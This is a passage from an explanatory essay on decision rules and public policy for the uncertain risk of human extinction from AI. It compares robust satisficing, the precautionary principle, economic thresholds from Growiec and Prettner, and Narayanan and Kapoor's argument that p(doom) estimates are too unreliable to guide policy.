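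Policy analysts who plan for water shortages and climate change often use a fourth rule, robust satisficing. They look for an option that does acceptably well on most of the plausible assumptions, even if it isn't the best on any of them. The philosophers Andreas Mogensen and David Thorstad asked in *Tough Enough?* (2022) whether this rule implicitly relies on the probabilities it is supposed to do without.

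In the example, if the society accepts any expected value of −1 or better, going ahead is acceptable as long as the risk is below about 2%. Risks below that level cover a tenth of the range from 0.01% to 20% when measured in percentage points, but about 70% of it when measured in factors of ten. Whether going ahead does acceptably well on "most" of the range therefore depends on the choice of scale, as it did for van Fraassen's cubes.

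| Rule | If waiting is safe | If waiting carries a 5% risk |
|---|---|---|
| Best worst-case expected value | Wait | Wait |
| Equal weight on the best and worst cases | Wait | Wait |
| Maximality | Either | Either |
| Robust satisficing, with −1 as the standard | Wait | Go ahead |
| Treating the risk of going ahead as zero | Go ahead | Go ahead |

In one case, robust satisficing recommends going ahead because waiting always scores −5, which is below the standard, while going ahead sometimes meets it. If the standard were −5, it would recommend waiting. None of the four rules gives the same advice as treating the risk as zero, and all four rank going ahead with the cheap precaution above going ahead without it.

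### When is it reasonable to plan for the worst?

The precautionary principle has a weak form and a strong form. Governments adopted the weak form in the Rio Declaration at a United Nations conference in 1992. Under the declaration, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. The weak form therefore implies that (a) does not support (c), but it leaves open how much to spend. The strong form forbids any activity that might cause a catastrophe until its supporters have shown that it is safe.

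Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar, argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the strong form of the precautionary principle forbids everything, including doing nothing. Strict testing of medicines protects some patients from side effects while others die waiting for a cure. A country that gives up nuclear power may burn more coal. In the example, the strong form rules out both going ahead and waiting if both could end in extinction.

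Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule always recommends something, because some option always has the least bad worst case. But its recommendation can change when someone imagines a new disaster. If a critic persuades the society that the risk of waiting could be as high as 30%, the worst case for waiting becomes −30, and the rule recommends going ahead, which has a worst case of −19.2. People who rely on worst cases therefore have to look equally hard for them in both options.

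In *Maximin* (2020), Sunstein called worst-case rules generally a terrible idea for regulation because they sacrifice large benefits to avoid unlikely losses. He made an exception for some cases of Knightian uncertainty in which the worst case is a catastrophe. The exception is harder to apply if avoiding the catastrophe is very expensive or means giving up the chance of "miracles", enormous benefits whose probability is also unknown.

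The philosopher Stephen Gardiner adapted similar conditions from John Rawls in *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006). He argues that planning for the worst is reasonable if people have no reliable probabilities, care little about gains beyond what they can guarantee, and could hardly accept some of the outcomes the alternatives might bring. Extinction clearly meets the third condition, and anyone who says that nobody can justify a probability for it has granted the first. Radical uncertainty is therefore a better reason for caution than for going ahead. An optimist should dispute that the second condition is met, since someone with a fatal illness cares a great deal about what AI might add to medicine.

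### Small chances of enormous losses

As the loss from extinction grows, the acceptable risk shrinks. Extinction would prevent every future life. If that makes it a trillion times as bad as the technology is good, a risk of one in a trillion is enough to forbid going ahead. Philosophers call the extreme version of this problem Pascal's mugging. A stranger threatens some unimaginable harm unless you hand over your wallet, and however little you believe him, he can always threaten something worse to make up for your doubt.

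Hardly any activity, including safety research, is certain to have less than a one-in-a-trillion chance of causing human extinction. When both options carry tiny risks, the decision depends on which risk is slightly larger, and nobody can tell because the estimates are guesses. Ord and colleagues made much the same point about dropping a pencil.

One remedy is to ignore all probabilities below some level, such as one in a million. But a society that faces 10,000 independent risks of one in two million each would then ignore all of them, even though its total chance of disaster is about 0.5%. This repeats the mistake of judging an outcome by the probability of each scenario instead of their total. A ceiling on how bad an outcome can be would also stop the mugger, although people will disagree about where to put it.

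Even so, a worse outcome does deserve attention at a lower probability. Price (2023), a Cambridge philosopher, complains in *Big Bang, Low Bar* that even well-qualified commentators forget this. His main example is an editorial in *Nature* that urged people to stop talking about an AI doomsday and attend to the present harms of AI. Price answers that people can do both, and that the journal couldn't have had the expertise to dismiss the danger as confidently as the stakes require.

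He suggests the safety record of commercial aviation, roughly one serious accident in 10 million flights, as a crude upper limit on acceptable risk. NASA's managers said they aimed for one catastrophic failure in 100,000 launches of the Space Shuttle, while its engineers thought the real figure was about one in 100. Price thinks the Pascal's mugging objection is reasonable but doesn't apply to AI at present, because worried experts give probabilities that are "very far from tiny".

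He is right about that, but his comparison with aviation leaves out the benefits of the technology and the risk of waiting. In the example, a limit of one in 10 million would make sense only if extinction were about 10 million times as bad as the technology is good.

A very low threshold is easier to defend for investigating a danger than for giving up a technology. In the earlier example, the AI was 90% likely to be fairly safe, with a 0.1% risk, but might be very dangerous, so the overall risk was about 5.1%. A society that can safely wait should therefore do so, which has a value of 0. If research could reveal which kind of AI it faces, the society could go ahead only if the AI is the safer kind, raising the expected value to 0.81. The research would be worth up to about four-fifths of the technology's benefit.

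### Thresholds from economics

Economists have tried to replace invented figures like 1 and 100 with estimates of how much people value growth and survival. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) imagine a benevolent planner who decides for humanity whether to build AI that can do every economically valuable task better than people. Building it would raise consumption growth from 1.75% to 30% a year, but would carry a one-off chance that everyone dies at once. The planner discounts future wellbeing at 3% a year.

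The answer depends mostly on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. The model measures wellbeing at consumption *C* as

u(*C*) = (*C*^(1−θ) − 1) / (1 − θ)

where a higher θ means that riches lose their value faster. If θ is above 1, wellbeing has a ceiling that no amount of growth can break through. Growiec and Prettner consider 1.5 realistic, and at that value the planner should build the AI only if the risk is below 0.28%. (One sentence of the paper misprints this as 0.0028%.) At a θ of 1, where there is no ceiling, the planner would accept a 45% chance of extinction. At 2, the limit is about 0.001%.

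These thresholds also depend on a less visible assumption about how far today's consumption exceeds subsistence. The model measures consumption in multiples of a subsistence level, at which being alive is worth no more than being dead. The published thresholds are all consistent with a value of 47,000 for today's consumption. If people now consume $47,000 a year on average, subsistence would be one dollar a year. With θ at 1.5, people in the model already enjoy 99.5% of the greatest possible wellbeing, so the most they could gain from AI is tiny compared with what they would lose through extinction.

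The same formulas give much higher limits if today's consumption is 100 times subsistence, which seems more realistic. People then have 90% of the greatest possible wellbeing when θ is 1.5.

| θ | Acceptable risk, as published | Acceptable risk if consumption is 100 times subsistence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 64% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | 6.2% |
| 2 | 0.001% | 0.5% |

AI that cured diseases would raise the limits further, because it would save lives as well as make people richer, and an extra year of life doesn't lose its value the way an extra car does. Growiec and Prettner accept this but reply that AI might also increase other dangers, for example by designing deadly pathogens.

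So economic theory doesn't supply a threshold that everyone has to accept. Its result on safety spending is more robust. Even with θ at 1, where the planner is very willing to gamble, Growiec and Prettner find that the planner would give up 87.5% of consumption every year, forever, to remove a 10% chance of immediate extinction. With consumption at 100 times subsistence, the figure is still about 77%. By one estimate they cite, the world spent around $50 million on reducing catastrophic risks from AI in 2020. But the calculation assumes that the money would remove the danger completely, and nobody knows how to do that. The result is a strong argument for spending more if the spending has a fair chance of working.

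### Do governments need a probability they can justify?

All these thresholds are useful only to someone with at least a rough idea of the risk. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments have no estimate they can justifiably use. They object to basing public policy on forecasts of extinction, but not to making such forecasts as an academic exercise or using them to guide private decisions.

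They start from the liberal democratic principle that the state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Someone who publishes odds for a horse race doesn't have to explain them, because nobody has to bet. A government that restricts the release of open AI models, which anyone can download and adapt, deprives the people and companies who would have benefited from them. It owes them a reason, and if that reason is a probability, it must be able to explain where the probability came from.

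Narayanan and Kapoor think a forecaster can try to convince a sceptic in only three ways. The first is an inductive estimate, which relies on past cases, but they think extinction by AI has no suitable reference class. The second is a deductive estimate, which relies on a theory. In one of Conan Doyle's stories, Sherlock Holmes puts the chance of catching a thief at exactly two-thirds because he has worked out that the man is searching six plaster busts for a hidden jewel, and only which bust contains it is left to chance. Nobody has a theory like that for AI. Some researchers have estimated how much computing power a human-level system would need by comparing it with the brain, but Narayanan and Kapoor find the assumptions tenuous, and the result would not show whether people would lose control of the system.

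That leaves subjective estimates, which they call "feelings dressed up as numbers". They think a forecaster's good record is no reason to trust her estimate of extinction risk, because no record can show skill at forecasting extinction. They also suspect that the estimates are too high, partly because a high p(doom) has become a sign of commitment within the AI safety community.

Officials may respond to such a number in almost any way. Lina Khan, then chair of the Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%. But in a cost-benefit calculation with billions of lives at stake, even a 1% probability could justify stopping AI development altogether. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should reject restrictions on AI development and choose policies that make sense across a range of estimates and help even if the risk is negligible.

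Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) report in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that there is no consensus on the best way to model the risks of AI. The European Union's AI Act and a Californian law both call for developers to assess these risks but largely leave the method undefined. A code of practice under the AI Act calls for "state of the art" methods but doesn't define them. Nuclear engineers can list most of the ways a reactor might fail and estimate the chance of each. That is much harder for AI systems because people use them for many purposes and in many settings.

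### Who has to justify what?

Governments also owe a justification to people who might die because of a technology. If officials allow a company to develop AI because they consider the risk negligible, they are acting on a controversial belief that reasonable people can reject. The principle that governments shouldn't act on such beliefs therefore counts against allowing AI development as well as restricting it, so a government can't use it to choose between them.

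Narayanan and Kapoor say the burden of proof lies with those who want to restrict freedom, and for this reason they don't discuss why forecasters might underestimate the danger. Price puts it on those who oppose restrictions. He quotes the philosopher Heather Douglas, who contrasts courts with emergency rooms. Courts let some guilty people go because convicting the innocent is so bad, while emergency rooms examine many healthy people because missing a heart attack is so bad. The burden depends on which mistake is worse, and Price, unlike Narayanan and Kapoor, treats missing a real danger from AI as worse than restricting freedom unnecessarily.

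The comparison with emergency rooms fits better when the possible mistakes are delay and extinction, because keeping a healthy patient overnight does her little harm. A permanent ban on a useful technology would do a lot of harm, so its supporters should have to prove much more than supporters of a safety test.

One reader of the 2024 essay made a simpler objection. Narayanan and Kapoor claim that restrictions are unnecessary and would probably increase the risk, but they can't be confident of that if nobody can estimate the risk. And if policies should help even when the risk is negligible, shouldn't they also help when it is high?

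Requiring a policy to help even at a negligible risk can let the lowest estimates alone rule it out. If "negligible" means zero, the precaution in the example that gives up 0.4% of the gain fails, because there is no danger to prevent. Yet it is worthwhile at every risk from 0.01% to 20%. Elsewhere in the essay, Narayanan and Kapoor say that Khan's 15% is about a thousand times too high for an optimist, which suggests that they would count about 0.015% as a low risk. The precaution is worthwhile at that level, so a government could impose it and still meet their standard, which rules out much less than their conclusion does.

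In reply to the 2024 essay, forecasters have argued that officials can learn from how an estimate changes. In mid-December 2021, users of the forecasting site Metaculus put the chance of a Russian invasion of Ukraine at 34%. By 11 February 2022 they had raised it to 70%, while some newspapers were still predicting that Russia wouldn't invade. Russia invaded on 24 February. The example shows that forecasts can help governments even when an event has few precedents. But these forecasters could watch troops gathering at the border, and the outcome was known within weeks. People estimating the chance of extinction by AI have neither advantage, so the example better supports forecasting the warning signs of a disaster than forecasting extinction itself.

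Another reader pointed out that a policymaker needs to know how much a policy would change the risk, which a p(doom) doesn't measure. Most people who give one have already allowed for the precautions they expect others to take. Someone who puts the risk at 20% but thinks a pause would make no difference has no reason to support the pause, while someone who puts it at 0.1% but thinks a cheap test would halve it has a good reason to support the test. Officials can therefore make some progress without settling the size of the risk, by asking what each policy would achieve if the danger were real.

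### Policies for people who disagree

Narayanan and Kapoor later developed this part of their argument in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They prefer policies that remain helpful, or at least do no harm, if the assumptions behind them turn out to be wrong. This is fairer than the 2024 standard, because the assumption that AI is safe may also be wrong.

They recommend resilience, which means preparing society to limit the damage from accidents and attacks of many kinds. Their "no regret" policies include early warning systems, protection for whistleblowers, compulsory reporting of harmful incidents, and more technical expertise in government. They oppose attempts to keep powerful AI in a few hands because the knowledge needed to build it is already widespread and a society that relies on such controls has little protection when they fail.

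One group of their policies, which includes encouraging competition and the release of open models, doesn't meet the new standard. They admit these policies could make a superintelligent AI harder to control, but still recommend pursuing them cautiously while being ready to change course. That is reasonable for someone who thinks superintelligence is far off, but it relies on that forecast, and nobody can recall an open model once people have downloaded it.

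By 2026 their position had changed little. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published that May, again argues for resilience and asks why governments have been so reluctant to invest in it. The blogger Stephen Downes, who disagrees with the essay, says it objects to extraordinary interventions partly because they tend to restrict activities over anticipated rather than demonstrated harms. *At a glance*, the index to their newsletter AI as Normal Technology, still lists the 2024 essay among its foundational pieces. In Mounk's 2026 interview, *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan included existential threats among the "valid things to worry about", though he expects the effects of AI to take decades.

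Requiring demonstrated harm before tightening the rules works well for dangers that start small, since a government can respond to the first accidents, but it can't work for a danger whose first clear demonstration is extinction. Resilience has the same limit, because it helps survivors recover and extinction leaves no survivors. Resilience could still reduce the chance of extinction if the disaster develops in stages, so people who expect a sudden disaster should give it less weight.

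LawAI, a research institute, argues instead that governments should keep their options open, because nobody knows what powerful AI will be able to do or how best to control it. In the example, this reasoning favours delay, since a society that waits a year can still go ahead later but can't recover from extinction. However, delay can also do irreversible harm, because a rival may take the lead and patients may die in the meantime.

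People with very different probabilities can often agree on the next step. In *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (2025), Kapoor and several co-writers compared his and Narayanan's view with that of *AI 2027*, a scenario in which superintelligent AI arrives within a few years. They found that the two camps disagreed fundamentally about the long term but wanted many of the same policies in the short term. The precaution in the example shows how this can happen. If it reduced the gain by 0.4%, people who put the risk at 0.01% and people who put it at 20% should both want it. If it reduced the gain by 20%, only those who put the risk above about 0.4% should want it.
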